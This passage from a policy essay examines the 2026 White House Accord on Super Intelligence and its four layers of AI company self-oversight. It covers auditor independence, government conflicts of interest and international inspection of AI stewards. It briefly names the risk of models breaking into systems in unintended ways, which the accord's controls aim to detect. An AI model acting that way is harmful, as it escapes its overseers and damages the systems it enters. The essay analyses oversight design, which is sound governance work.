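The most prominent promise of outside checks came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

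- run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

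The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

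Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

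Because the promise has a deadline, anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year. But the dates are in an odd order. The board committee may not meet until a month after the company has hired the auditor, so managers could choose the auditor that will assess them. Sarbanes-Oxley gave that choice to independent directors to prevent this. The auditor may also start before the standards for judging the controls are ready.

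The minimum standards due in January cover the companies' controls but not the auditors. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune, that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, one might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review.

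Desai heads Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would probably benefit from the qualifications and accreditation she recommends. Strict rules of that kind might also shut out small nonprofits that understand models better than they understand audit procedure. But she describes the gap accurately. Business Standard's *US AI accord*, which has no stake in accreditation, also notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

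The accord serves the first of O'Neill's purposes for an audit better than the second. A board committee that reads a harsh report may well force managers to act. But the four layers don't require the company to show that report to anyone outside, so the hospital may learn only that an auditor exists.

### When the government has a stake

The obvious way to end the regress for companies is to make a government the final checker. A government can compel access and punish lies, and it doesn't depend on an AI company's fees. But it may want other things from the company, such as economic growth or a military advantage.

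The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes the US administration as using regulatory review, grants and lawsuits to rapidly grow the American AI industry. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with its policy. The federal government was thus leaving the companies largely to police themselves while trying to remove some of the others who could oversee them.

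Political checks can also change quickly. Trump repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules within hours of returning to office in 2025. When Trump announced a new AI policy in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

A government with a stake in the result might pass a company it regards as a national champion, or fail one whose managers have criticised it, and the hospital couldn't tell from the verdict that this had happened. A separate inspection office with a fixed budget and a duty to publish its reasons would help. So would letting states and foreign regulators do their own inspections, since they are unlikely to share all of the government's interests.

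If the government is the steward, it can appoint the inspector, declare the evidence secret and prosecute anyone who leaks it. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017), in *Guarding the guardians*, use an economic model to ask how anyone can restrain the powerful when nobody has authority over them. In their model, self-interested rulers can commit to respecting other people's rights only if they share power more widely than they will later want to. More people then benefit from the existing arrangement and have a reason to defend it.

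An inspector of a government's AI would be best protected if many people stood to lose from her dismissal. In the British House of Commons, a member of the opposition chairs the committee that examines public spending. The opposition gains by exposing failures, and the governing party has some reason to leave the committee's powers alone, because it expects to be in opposition one day. A similar committee with security clearance could question the officials who run a dangerous model. But a small cleared group may grow close to the agency it oversees, and it can't tell the public much of what it learns.

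These checks do little to protect a hospital abroad, because the government and the opposition may both be content to let the model be used against foreigners. Only other states could check the steward for it. A rival state would want to inspect thoroughly, but the steward would be very unlikely to let its inspectors in, and people would discount its accusations. An allied state might get access, but if it depends on the steward for its own defence, it may hesitate to write a harsh report for fear of losing that protection, much as Andersen feared losing Enron as a client. The steward could admit a joint team that included some states that don't depend on it for defence, and let each member publish a dissent. It would agree to this only if it wanted other countries' confidence badly enough.
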